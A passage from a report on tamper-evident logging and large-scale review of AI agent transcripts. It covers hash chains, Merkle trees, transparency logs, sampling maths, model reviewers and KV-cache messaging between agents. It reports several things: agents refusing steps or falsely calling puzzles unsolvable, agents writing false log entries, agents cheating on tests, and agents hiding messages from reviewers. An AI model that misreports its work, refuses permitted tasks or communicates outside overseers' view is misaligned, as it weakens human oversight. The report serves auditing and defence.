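| 3 | B pays the supplier $14,000 | 9c07 | e25b |

Now suppose the engineer responsible for A changes "about" to "at most" in entry 1, so that B appears to have broken a clear limit. Changing even one character gives an entry a completely different hash. When an auditor recomputes the hash of entry 1, the result is b640, but entry 2 contains 3fa1, so the check fails. The check between entries 2 and 3 still passes, so entry 2 is intact and the change must be in entry 1.

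The engineer could hide this by writing b640 into entry 2, recomputing that entry's hash and updating entry 3 to match. At the hashing speeds Sharif gives, repairing a million entries this way would take about two minutes. The repaired chain would pass every internal check, but entry 3 would no longer have the fingerprint e25b, so an auditor who noted e25b on the day of the purchase could tell that someone had rewritten the log. A hash chain therefore protects the log from its keeper only if someone else holds a recent fingerprint.

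The last entry has the same weakness, because no later entry contains its fingerprint. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a 10,000-entry log. The chain alone revealed the changes at nine positions, but not those to the final entry. A competent insider would also repair the later fingerprints, which their simulated forger evidently didn't do, so this result doesn't show how often the chain would reveal real forgeries.

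### Proving one record among a million

An auditor checking one payment in a chain of a million entries may have to hash all of them, and the company has to hand over many unrelated records. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, avoids both problems.

With B's "order placed" added as entry 4, the log has four entries, whose hashes are a, b, c and d. The program hashes a and b together to get x, and c and d together to get y. It then hashes x and y together to get the root, a single fingerprint for the whole log.

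To prove that the payment in entry 3 is in the log, the company gives the auditor that entry, d and x. The auditor hashes the entry to get c, combines c with d to get y, combines x with y, and compares the result with the root it received earlier. The proof needs two extra hashes and discloses none of the other entries. Each doubling of the log adds one more hash, so a proof for one record among a million (about 2²⁰) needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a 3-kilobyte proof was enough for a log of 80 million events.

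A similar proof shows that entries have only been added to a log. If four more entries arrive, the old root becomes one of the two hashes directly below the new root. The operator supplies the other hash, and the auditor can confirm, without rereading the first four entries, that they haven't changed.

### Signatures, timestamps and public logs

A digital signature shows which key was used to sign a record. The company's recording program signs with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder who edits the database without the secret key can't re-sign the altered chain. Signatures don't protect the log from the company, which can sign a new version at any time.

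A trusted timestamp makes it harder for a company to rewrite its own logs undetected. The company sends a hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs both. If the company rewrites its January log in March, it can't get a January timestamp for the new version. Sharif estimates that each request takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, so it makes sense to timestamp one root for many records.

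The company can also register its hashes in a public log that someone else runs. The best-known model is Certificate Transparency. Websites identify themselves to browsers with certificates, and a hacked or dishonest issuer could give a criminal a certificate for someone else's site. Public logs of certificates let site owners look for certificates they never requested. The logs are Merkle trees, so their operators can prove that a certificate is in the log and that they haven't removed older ones.

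The IETF has generalised this approach in SCITT, a standard for supply-chain records. An organisation signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service, which checks the statement against its admission rules, adds it to the log and returns a signed receipt. Anyone who knows the service's public key can check the receipt offline. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) compares this registration process to notarisation. The statement may still be false, but its signer can't later deny having made it.

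Kühlewind and Birkholz would use SCITT for agents' records. So far the standard covers only the general architecture. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026) describes a programming interface for SCITT services, which was still a draft in May 2026.

### Two versions of the same log

The operator of a log could show the buyer one version and the supplier another. Each version would have its own root, valid proofs and valid signatures, so the firms could detect the deception only by comparing roots.

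Certificate Transparency's designers recognised this problem and wanted users to exchange the roots they had seen, but left the method for later. Syta and colleagues proposed witnesses, independent parties that sign each new root before users accept it. A witness should refuse to sign a root that conflicts with an earlier one, so an operator could get conflicting roots accepted only if enough witnesses colluded. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering important records in several logs and checking that they agree.

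Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. In their tests, a hash chain and Merkle tree alone revealed none of ten forked logs, while comparison with the published roots revealed all ten.

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is the only option they considered that doesn't require the disputing firms to agree on a trusted third party in advance. The firms still need to know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, and they have to arrange access to the records separately because the blockchain holds only hashes. The pump buyer and its supplier already have a contract, so they could name a timestamping authority or transparency log in it. The researchers accept that this may be cheaper and simpler, but they didn't test their system against either alternative.

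### False and missing entries

None of these methods shows that an entry was true when it was written. If B records "order placed" when the supplier has rejected the order, the log will preserve the false statement. *An investigation of 70,000 agent messages* describes false entries in real transcripts. Seyedkazemi Ardebili warns that a person with the signing key can produce a false record that passes every later check. An intruder who takes over the recording program can do the same from that moment on, although earlier entries stay protected if their root is already stored where the intruder can't reach it.

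These checks also don't show that the log is complete. Zhao's signed log with three of the four emails, described earlier, would have passed all of them. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes numbering the messages on each channel. If the log of messages from B to C contains numbers 1, 2 and 4, a reviewer knows that message 3 is missing. This catches later deletions and some failures to record, but a message that bypasses the recorder never gets a number, and a dishonest recorder can skip a message and give its number to the next one.

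Omissions can also come from a deliberate engineering choice. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric system never makes an agent wait for the recorder, so it drops or summarises events when storage is full or unreachable. In ten test scenarios, it recorded every expected model call and every call made through MCP. But it captured only 65 per cent of the kinds of evidence the scenarios required, mainly because it didn't yet support the rest. Sharif takes the opposite approach for high-risk systems and requires a record before any money moves. For the pump order, it seems sensible to hold B's payment until the record is safely stored, but to accept an occasional gap in the log of web pages B read, provided the log notes the gap.

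### Independent recorders and matching copies

If B writes its own log, a malicious instruction that makes it pay the wrong supplier can also make it log a payment to the right one. A program that B can't alter should therefore write the record and sign it with a key that B can't use. Sardianos and colleagues would place recorders at five points: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, changes to memory and delegations. The recorder for delegations would capture "about $10,000" as A sent it, whatever A or B later reported.

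This deals with an untrustworthy agent but not an untrustworthy company. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if an operator runs the log within its own systems, others still have to trust the operator. The supplier should therefore record the exchange too, and someone should compare the two copies.

Suppose the buyer's copy of the quote is for $14,000 and the supplier's is for $12,000. If the supplier's gateway signed the quote when sending it, the buyer can prove that its version came from the supplier. If only the supplier has a copy of some message, the buyer may have deleted it or never received it, and a signed acknowledgement would show which happened. If both firms agree to change their copies, comparing them won't reveal the change unless one firm had already registered a hash elsewhere. Sardianos and colleagues conclude that no design can stop a dishonest recorder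 within one organisation, and that a design can only make the dishonesty visible as a conflict with another organisation's records.

The handover from A to B is harder to protect because the buyer holds both copies. Sharif suggests keeping a searchable database for everyday use and an append-only one controlled by a compliance team or outside auditor. A program would compare them hourly or daily, and any difference would indicate tampering or lost data.

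Alternatively, the service that an agent calls can keep the evidence. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a protocol for this called Sello. When B pays for the pumps, the payment service writes a receipt, encrypts it so that only the buyer can read it, signs it and puts it in a public log with independent witnesses. B never has the signing key. The buyer can later retrieve the receipts for B's access token and compare them with its own log.

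Sello can't reveal an action if no participating service was involved, or if the service colludes with the agent's operator. The public log could also return ten receipts when it holds twenty, and all ten would pass their checks. The buyer could rule this out by downloading the whole log, or services could do so by registering each receipt in several logs. The biggest obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts. Figuera put adoption at zero in May 2026. A large buyer could require receipts in its contracts, but a consumer couldn't.

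### The price of keeping everything

The cryptography is cheap.

| Source | Protection | Time per record | Size of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Hash chain, Merkle tree, blockchain | 0.048 ms | 512 bytes |
| Figuera | Signed and encrypted receipt | 0.45 ms | 467 bytes |
| Sharif | Hash chain and signature | About 2 ms | 500–800 bytes |

Aegis took longer, at 8.3 milliseconds, but it also checks each call against the company's rules. These figures come from small tests, mostly with artificial workloads, and leave out the time needed to reach an outside log. In a larger test on 314 machines, NovaFabric lost no records but couldn't accept more than about 62 uploads a second. The slowest 1 per cent of uploads took almost 27 seconds or longer. Since each upload covers a whole run, the limit on uploads per second would matter only to a very large operator.

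A company with a hundred agents that each perform 200 actions a day would have 7.3 million actions a year to store. We assume one model call per action, at the average size from the OpenAI session described earlier, which is about 23,000 tokens, or 92 kilobytes at four bytes per token. For agents that work by looking at a screen, we assume a 2-megabyte screenshot per action. We also assume that storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month.

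| What the company keeps | Size per action | One year's records | Monthly cost of storing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index entries with hashes | 512 bytes | 3.7 GB | $0.07 |
| Text of every model call | 92 KB | 672 GB | $13 |
| Screenshot of every action | 2 MB | 14.6 TB | $292 |

The text estimate is high because each model call repeats much of the conversation so far, and a company could store the repeated parts only once. Even without that saving, a bank with 10,000 such agents would pay only about $1,300 a month to keep a year's text. This makes it hard to accept Srikumar and Nguyen's view that storage costs would stop a bank from logging everything. Backups, search and security would add to the bill, though. A complete archive is also valuable to thieves and to opponents in a lawsuit.

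The cost of publishing roots depends on where the company publishes them. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing one root per 100 events costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. For the example company, that is about $170 or $500,000 a year. Its agents would take about seven minutes to produce 100 events, and during that time someone could still alter the newest entries. Publishing ten times as often would shorten this to under a minute and cost ten times as much. These costs are projections based on assumed fees, and actual fees change a lot.

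### Erasing someone from a permanent log

Suppose C's quote included a warehouse worker's name and mobile number, and the worker later asks the buyer to erase them. EU data protection law gives people this right in many circumstances. But if the buyer deletes the details from the chained log, the next check will fail just as it would after a forgery. The problem is worse with blockchains because, according to the European Data Protection Board's guidance (EDPB, 2026), they have no standard process for deleting transactions, yet the organisations using them must still be able to erase and correct personal data.

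One answer is to keep only hashes in the chain and store the text separately. The company can then delete the quote without breaking the chain. It could also keep the hashes for years and most of the text for a shorter period, as Sardianos and colleagues suggest, subject to any legal minimum (see *Who must keep records and who may inspect them*). Once the text is deleted, a reviewer can only check whether a copy from somewhere else matches the hash. If the company deletes A's instruction after six months, a reviewer without another copy can't find out after that that it said "about".

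A hash may itself be personal data, according to the European Data Protection Board, which also considers a hash without an added secret value generally insufficient protection (reported in PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain*, 2026). The company should therefore use the random value described earlier and destroy it along with the text, so that nobody can later test guesses against the hash.

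Encryption helps when copies of the text are scattered across backups, because destroying the only key makes every copy unreadable at once, at least until someone breaks the cipher. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own key but derive it from a key for the whole batch, so destroying the event's key achieves nothing while the batch key survives. They recommend destroying or replacing the batch key, but their formulas derive that key from a master secret, so anyone with the secret could recreate it. Independent random keys would avoid the problem and take up only about 230 megabytes a year for the example company. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the law. Whether it does may depend on the country and on what the remaining data reveal.

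If personal data are already in the chain, the company can replace the entry with what Sharif calls a tombstone, which keeps the entry's identifier, time and hash and adds the reason for the deletion. The program that checks the chain uses the saved hash in place of the missing entry. But a company under investigation could use the same method to remove an embarrassing message and call it a privacy request. A second party should therefore approve each deletion and sign the tombstone. NovaFabric produces a signed statement when it removes passwords and similar secrets from a record, so a reviewer can at least see that something was removed and by whom.

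Companies can also reduce the need for deletion by limiting who can read the records. If they encrypt each event with its own key, an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive only those three keys and use Merkle proofs to confirm that the events belong to the log. Access stays limited only if the investigation is cooperative, because a court that obtains the batch key can open everything in the batch.

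Public logs reveal some information even when their contents are encrypted. Anyone can see which service signed a Sello receipt and which receipts belong to the same access token, so a competitor could count a customer's purchases. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that even a bare hash shows that an interaction took place and when. A company that registers one root a day reveals much less than one that registers every purchase, but it also has up to a day to alter the newest entries before anyone outside holds their hash.

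## Searching very large sets of agent transcripts

The example company with a hundred agents has 7.3 million actions on file after a year. If nobody has complained, a reviewer has to search them without knowing whether they contain any problems.

The usual sequence is to filter the transcripts, sample what is left, have a model label the sample, group the findings, and have people check the passages they are based on. If it is practical to have a model read everything that passes the filter, the sample is used to test the model instead.

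### From a question to a set of passages

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) works through an example in which agents did unexpectedly badly on 40 computer-security puzzles, attempting each one ten times. The researchers removed incomplete runs, read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found agents declining to continue because a step was "too dangerous". They then searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many different ways.

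The researchers gave a model reviewer definitions of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. In early trials on small batches, the reviewer sometimes tried to continue the puzzle instead of grading the transcript, so they had to rewrite its instructions. They then tested it on 400 transcripts, and its labels matched a researcher's 99.0 per cent of the time. The comparison also turned up agents that gave up and claimed the puzzle was unsolvable, so the researchers widened one definition to include them.

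That result is close to the best possible, but the task was fairly easy because refusals are usually explicit and one person supplied the correct answers. Dubois and colleagues also checked the revised definition against the same labelled transcripts, which is a weaker test than using new ones. They warn that model reviewers do better with explicit signs than with subtle ones.

For the pump order, the filter might keep only tasks that ended in a payment. The model reviewer would answer a narrow question, such as whether the amount paid exceeded the limit in the principal's original instruction. The company could then group the overspends by apparent cause, such as a careless paraphrase or a summary that left out the limit. Finally, a person would read the manager's instruction, A's handover and the payment record.

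People need to do this last step because model reviewers sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. Dubois and colleagues recommend making the reviewer cite the relevant passage, which reduces such errors and makes the rest easier to spot. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation did this when it searched for cheating in its tests of AI models. CAISI (2025) had three model reviewers score each transcript, and each had to give a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. It reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5. (METR's experience with analysis agents is in *An investigation of 70,000 agent messages*.)

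### What a random sample can find

Suppose a collection contains m bad conversations and a reviewer reads a randomly chosen share q of the whole. Each bad conversation has a probability of 1 − q of being left out, so the probability that the sample contains at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^m.

| Bad conversations in the collection | Chance that a 1% sample contains one or more | Share to read for a 95% chance |
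|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.3% |

Random sampling therefore works well for discovering a common fault but very poorly for finding a single disastrous conversation. The 63 per cent is only the chance of learning that a problem exists. On average, a 1 per cent sample contains one of the 100 bad conversations and leaves the other 99 unread.

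The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad conversation it reads. If it recognises only 80 per cent of them, the 63 per cent figure falls to 55 per cent, and if it recognises only 20 per cent, the figure falls to 18 per cent.

If a careful reviewer reads 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no bad ones, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A collection of a million could still contain up to about 300 bad conversations.

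To sample exchanges between agents, the company should draw whole traces. If it drew transcripts independently, it would rarely get both A's and B's from the same exchange, as with the firms that each kept a random tenth of their records. Drawing whole traces requires joining the records, so a company that can't join them can't sample these exchanges properly.

Filtering can help far more than reading a little faster. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are bad, and 90 of those are among the 20,000 that involve a payment above some amount. A reviewer with time for 10,000 conversations would find an average of one bad conversation by sampling the whole collection, and 45 by sampling only those payment conversations. The company should still read some of the conversations the filter removed, because the other ten bad ones are among them. Dubois and colleagues suggest oversampling rare but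 important categories, and looking at runs that hit a limit or succeeded suspiciously quickly. Anyone estimating an overall rate from such a sample has to correct for the oversampling, so a conversation drawn at ten times the normal rate should get a tenth of the weight.

### Why most alarms can be false

A model could review every conversation in a set of a million, but even a small error rate would produce many errors. Suppose 100 of the conversations are bad, and the model catches 80 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It would raise 80 true alarms and 9,999 false ones (1 per cent of 999,900), so only about one alarm in 126 would be real. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, checking them all would take about 840 hours.

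| Method | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model reviewer reads everything | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| One model reviewer reads the 20,000 filtered conversations | 72 | 199 | 27% |
| Two model reviewers read everything and both must flag | 64 | 100 | 39% |

The last row optimistically assumes that the two reviewers make mistakes independently. Two copies of one model will tend to misread the same passages, and two different models may share some weaknesses. The filter also costs less, because the model reads a fiftieth as much.

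A 1 per cent false-alarm rate may be optimistic. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) reports that a full model audit detected 81.5 per cent of unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 11.8 per cent of safe ones. A version with a tuned pre-filter used less than a third of the tokens, detected 72.8 per cent of unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 5.9 per cent of safe ones. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 59,000 false alarms. Content moderation has similar problems. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), when one item in a thousand breaks a rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent makes about half of all detections false.

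### Estimating how many are bad

A company may want to know how common a fault is without finding every case. It can't just count the alarms, since a count of 10,079 would overstate the problem about a hundredfold. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and researchers now apply it to model reviewers.

Let θ be the true share of bad conversations, s the share of bad ones that the reviewer catches, and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. The total share flagged, p, consists of true and false alarms:

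p = sθ + f(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (s − f).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same result in slightly different notation. In the example, p is 0.010079, f is 0.01 and s is 0.8. The formula gives 0.000079/0.79, or 0.0001, which is the correct 100 in a million.

Nobody knows s and f exactly, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates them from a calibration set of cases that people have labelled. When bad conversations are rare, a tiny error in f makes the estimate very inaccurate, because the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers.

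| False-alarm rate the company assumes | Estimate when 100 in a million are bad | Estimate when 100,000 in a million are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 1,364 | 101,138 |
| 1.0% (correct) | 100 | 100,000 |
| 1.1% | −1,167 | 98,859 |

An error of 0.1 percentage points is easy to make. If people label 1,000 harmless conversations to measure a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the margin of error is about 0.6 points either way. A much larger calibration set would reduce this error, but even if the company knew the rate exactly, the number of false alarms in a million conversations would typically vary by about 100 by chance, which is as large as the number it is trying to estimate.

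The correction also fails if the reviewer can hardly tell good from bad, since s − f is then close to zero. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the margin of error can then grow sharply. The calibration set must resemble the conversations under review. A company that measures f on short, simple exchanges will probably underestimate it for long negotiations.

For rare faults, it is better to have people check the alarms. In the example, they would confirm 80 bad conversations, and dividing by 0.8 would give the correct total of 100. The number the reviewer missed would still be uncertain. If the 80 per cent came from a test in which the reviewer caught eight of ten known cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49 to 94 per cent, so the total could be anywhere from 85 to 163. That range is wide, but much more useful than one that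 runs below zero. Checking the alarms takes 840 hours, or about 23 if the company applies the payment filter first and accepts missing some cases.

### What current tools do

Several tools now handle parts of this sequence. Inspect Scout, a free library that the research organisation Meridian Labs built with AISI, runs "scanners" over transcripts. A scanner can be a text search or a model reviewer with instructions. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the tool can import transcripts from several other logging systems, handle multi-agent runs, process thousands of transcripts in parallel and compare a scanner's output with human labels. Dubois and colleagues used it for the refusal example.

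Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, turns an investigation into a short program. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes how a database query first selects the transcripts, for example failed runs of one model. A model then reads each transcript and answers a question about it, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist. In another step, a model reads all the answers and groups them by cause. A coding agent usually writes the program, but the user can inspect it and can require approval before any model reads the transcripts. If the user adds a step and reruns the program, Docent reuses the results of unchanged steps. A second investigator can also use the saved program to see which transcripts the first investigator left out.

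*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the data company Scale AI that looks for patterns nobody has specified in advance. Its "scout" agents read a small sample of transcripts and propose hypotheses. "Investigator" agents then test each hypothesis on every transcript, and the final report gives examples of each confirmed pattern and how often it occurs. The system found, for example, that when agents used Python to answer difficult academic questions, 94 of 112 wrong answers involved programs that ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model.

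In one test, experts who used these reports to improve an agent raised its performance by 30.4 percentage points, compared with 16.2 for the best alternative system. This is good evidence that the reports are useful, but it doesn't show how many problems they miss. The researchers measured coverage against a list pooled from the findings of the systems they compared, so a problem that every system missed would not count against any of them. The design also depends on the scouts' sample, because the investigators can test only hypotheses that a scout has proposed. If a fault affects 100 conversations in a million and the scouts read 1,000 at random, they have less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing it.

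Transect is the most useful of these tools for following a group of agents through one long task. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the tool on a run in which an agent had to research and write a machine-learning paper. The orchestrator made 554 tool calls and started subagents 79 times. Together, the agents generated almost 13 million tokens, 89 per cent of them by the subagents, so a reviewer who read only the orchestrator's transcript would have missed most of what happened.

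Transect puts the whole run on one timeline, numbered by the orchestrator's outputs. Some of its scanners use no model and copy facts from the record, such as when a subagent started or a person sent a message. Others use a model to label what the agents were doing, and a reviewer can click on a label to read the passage behind it. The built-in labels for subagents come from the orchestrator's instructions, so they show what it asked each subagent to do, which may differ from what the subagent did.

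A model labelled each of the orchestrator's 580 outputs five times and gave the same label every time for about 82 per cent. Pilditch and colleagues stress that this agreement measures stability, not accuracy, because a model can make the same mistake five times. Only two outputs received the label "hypothesising". The orchestrator may have hypothesised very little, or the method may have hidden it by allowing only one main label per output.

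They also traced how agents passed work to one another through shared files. They matched each recorded file access with an earlier write by a different session (a separately logged conversation or task). This produced 922 records across 131 sessions, including 346 that linked one subagent to another. After being told to fix the faults identified in a review of the draft paper, one subagent opened that review. The purpose of 558 accesses remained unclear, and opening a file doesn't prove that an agent used its contents. The tracing missed some shell commands and direct messages.

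Anthropic's Clio has a different purpose. It shows how people use an AI system without letting analysts read their conversations. As *Clio* (2024) explains, a model extracts features such as the topic from each conversation, and the system groups similar conversations and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. Analysts can start from a broad heading such as "writing assistance" and open narrower ones. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like Clio's, lists the safeguards: the model leaves out personal details, the system removes small groups (for example, those with fewer than 50 conversations), and another model checks each summary for anything private.

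Removing small groups protects privacy but makes rare faults harder to find. If 100 bad conversations fell into three similar-sized groups, a minimum group size of 50 would remove all of them. A company could use summaries like these to decide which kinds of conversation to examine more closely, but it would need another tool and access to the transcripts to find the pump order.

### How accurate model reviewers are

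In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) tested the automated quality checks on an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent was in commercial use, but a test program generated the conversations, each with five to nine customer turns. A model reviewer scored them for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. A separate automatic check decided whether each conversation passed.

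People then read the transcripts and tool calls. In one batch, they found nine recurring problems, and the automated system had caught two of them. In a set of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, none of which the pass-or-fail check had caught. The "one in five" in the title comes from a running estimate of about 18 per cent across batches.

However, the system around the model reviewer caused many of the failures to report a defect, so these figures are a limited measure of the model's ability. In a set of 220 conversations, the model wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs. Of these, 114 described problems with order confirmations or the contents of the cart, and it scored 113 of them under "brand voice" because it had no suitable category. None of the notes affected the result, because the pass-or-fail check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. Some of the notes may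 have been wrong, so the study doesn't show how well the model would do with better categories and a check that used its scores.

Problems that depended on several turns were the most likely to go undetected. In one conversation, the customer asked what was in the cart, then mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A reviewer has to compare the allergy with the cart to see the danger, which isn't apparent from a polite final reply. The pump order also requires comparing two facts, but they are in different agents' transcripts.

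The Rogan–Gladen correction also fails for the batch with no alarms. If p is zero, the formula gives an estimate of zero or less, even though people had found 23 defects. The test program favoured difficult conversations, so real customers would probably have met fewer of these problems. That doesn't affect Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that a check that raises no alarms provides no information about the true rate.

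Human annotators also miss defects. Two annotators independently read 80 of the conversations and agreed in 72 cases on whether there was a defect. One flagged 15 conversations and the other flagged nine. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a real defect that the other had found. A company that treats one person's labels as the truth may therefore overestimate how much its model reviewer catches.

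*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three model reviewers with people on 200 runs by coding agents. Three annotators answered four yes-or-no questions about each run, and the majority answer counted as correct.

| Question | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read the wrong set of files? | 96.5% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Did it fail to do what the user asked? | 72.0% | 68.5% | 70.5% |
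| Did it change its computing environment unnecessarily? | 92.5% | 98.0% | 74.0% |
| Did it waste computing resources? | 93.5% | 98.0% | 48.0% |

The percentages show how often each model agreed with the people. All three models did poorly on whether the agent had followed instructions, which is the question a reviewer of delegated work would most often ask. They did poorly because they had to track the agent's actions through a long log and judge the combined result.

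The 98 per cent figures are much less impressive than they look. Do and colleagues also calculated Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P₀ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P₀ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. For Claude's two 98 per cent results, κ was −0.01.

Suppose people find violations in two of the 200 runs, and the model misses both but flags two other runs. They agree on the remaining 196 runs, or 98 per cent of the total. But because both label 99 per cent of runs as harmless, chance alone would produce 98.02 per cent agreement, so κ is −0.01.

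Do and colleagues attribute the low values largely to a known quirk of κ when one answer is very common. Violations were rare in most kinds of task on the two questions about the environment and resources. But the low values still matter to anyone searching for rare misconduct, because high agreement in such a sample doesn't show that the model can find it. A better test would add enough known violations to measure how many the model catches, and separately measure its false alarms on ordinary runs. Gemini did well on the question about files, with a κ of 0.85, so model reviewers can be reliable when the question is concrete and the evidence is in the log.

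Newer models may do better than these three, but no model in these two studies or the refusal test had to compare several agents' accounts of the same task. A company would have to build its own test for exchanges like the pump order, perhaps by altering limits in copies of real traces and counting how many alterations the reviewer detects.

### Messages that people find hard to read

Agents that work together for a long time may write in shorthand that makes their messages harder for both human and model reviewers to understand and judge. If an agent reported "14k del, as prev", a reviewer might guess that "del" meant "delivered", but would need an earlier message to know what "as prev" referred to. A sample or search result may not include that message.

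Agents themselves lose track of such references. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of agents divided resources for projects that each agent kept private. The agents exchanged up to five messages each before both chose what to buy, and neither got anything if their combined requests exceeded the supply. The models could work out the best allocation when they worked alone with full information, but pairs still exceeded the supply in 15.7 per cent of 2,880 rounds.

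Agents misunderstood each other partly because they lost track of what they had referred to or committed to in earlier turns. Wiping one agent's memory of earlier rounds also lowered the share of rounds with the best joint result by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen 3.5 Flash and 6.3 for GPT-5 mini, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't benefit from shared history. If participants can misunderstand each other with the whole conversation available, an outside reader with only an excerpt is likely to do worse.

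Words can also mean different things to different agents, as "delivered" did for B and C. In *Trust at Machine Speed*, the AI researcher Chiu imagines a laboratory's agent ordering 500 units of a chemical. The supplier's agent confirms "the order" but matches it to a catalogue entry with a slightly different purity. The two then settle delivery and payment, and both logs show agreement at every step until the wrong chemical arrives. Chiu calls this "semantic drift". The example shows why a reviewer should check both the word and what each agent's system linked it to, such as a catalogue number.

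A message in a compact machine format may be meaningless to a person, but a program can translate it exactly if the company has kept the list of what each code means. The program needs the version of the list in use when the message was sent, since a later version may have given the same code another meaning.

### Agents that exchange numbers instead of text

Some researchers are trying to let agents communicate without any text. When a language model reads a passage, it calculates lists of numbers called keys and values for every token at every layer, stores them in a key-value cache (KV cache), and uses them to write what comes next. Normally, one agent writes a message, and the next has to read it and calculate its own cache. In the newer method, the first agent sends its cache instead, and the second continues almost as if it had read the same text itself.

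Copies of the same model can use each other's caches directly, but different models generally need a translation step, as *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains. Sharing caches is attractive because text loses some of what the sender has calculated and takes time to write and read. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) reports that its method was 8.5 times faster than communication by text when the two models had different contexts. The method in *Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026) needs no extra training and produced the first word of an answer up to 12.2 times faster than text exchange. It was also up to 8.6 percentage points more accurate than a single model working alone. *KVMARK* (2026) cites consistent gains in accuracy over text in tests of mathematics, common sense and programming.

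Communication between agents through caches instead of text is still at the research stage. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) describes agent systems in actual use as coordinating only through natural language. If the method spreads, it would create a serious gap in the record, because people can't read caches.

A cache is also large. In a model with 32 layers, each storing eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers per token, one token takes up 65,536 numbers, or about 131 kilobytes at two bytes per number. A handover of 10,000 tokens would take up 1.3 gigabytes as a cache, compared with about 40 kilobytes as text. One compression method keeps only 10 to 20 per cent of the positions, which would still leave at least 130 megabytes.

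If a company kept the cache, it could use a hash to show that nobody had altered it since. *KVMARK* proposes a watermark to detect changes made in transit between agents. A reviewer could not learn from either one what one agent had conveyed to the other. The reviewer could load the cache into the same model and ask it to describe the contents, but would have to trust that the description was complete.

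### Requiring agents to use plain language

The simplest remedy is to require agents to communicate in language that people can read. Chiu argues that natural language is the only medium that lets principals check what their agents agreed to and step in when something goes wrong. Readable messages also let a company search its records for a word, have a model from a different provider review them, and show the exchange to a supplier or a court. Agents could still hide messages in ordinary-looking text, so the rule makes review easier but doesn't guarantee that reviewers will see everything the agents communicated.

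The rule slows agents down, but the published figures exaggerate the delay for most tasks. If agents spend 10 per cent of a task's time exchanging information, making that part 8.5 times faster saves about 9 per cent of the total time. If they spend half their time on it, the saving is 44 per cent, and a company would have a strong reason to resist the rule. The loss of accuracy could matter more in fields such as medicine, where a reviewer might prefer a more accurate answer even if the record is poorer.

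Plain language also brings back the ambiguity that changed "at most" into "about". A sensible rule would therefore let agents use fixed fields for amounts, dates and permissions, as long as the company keeps a record of what the fields mean. It would also ask agents to say exactly what they are referring to instead of using phrases such as "the order".

The rule could also be stricter for some messages than for others. Copies of one model could exchange caches while working on a calculation whose result someone can check independently. Agents would have to use readable messages whenever they passed on authority, committed money or dealt with another organisation. A and B could then compare pump specifications in whatever form was fastest, but A would have to pass on the manager's limit in writing.

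## Finding which agent caused an outcome

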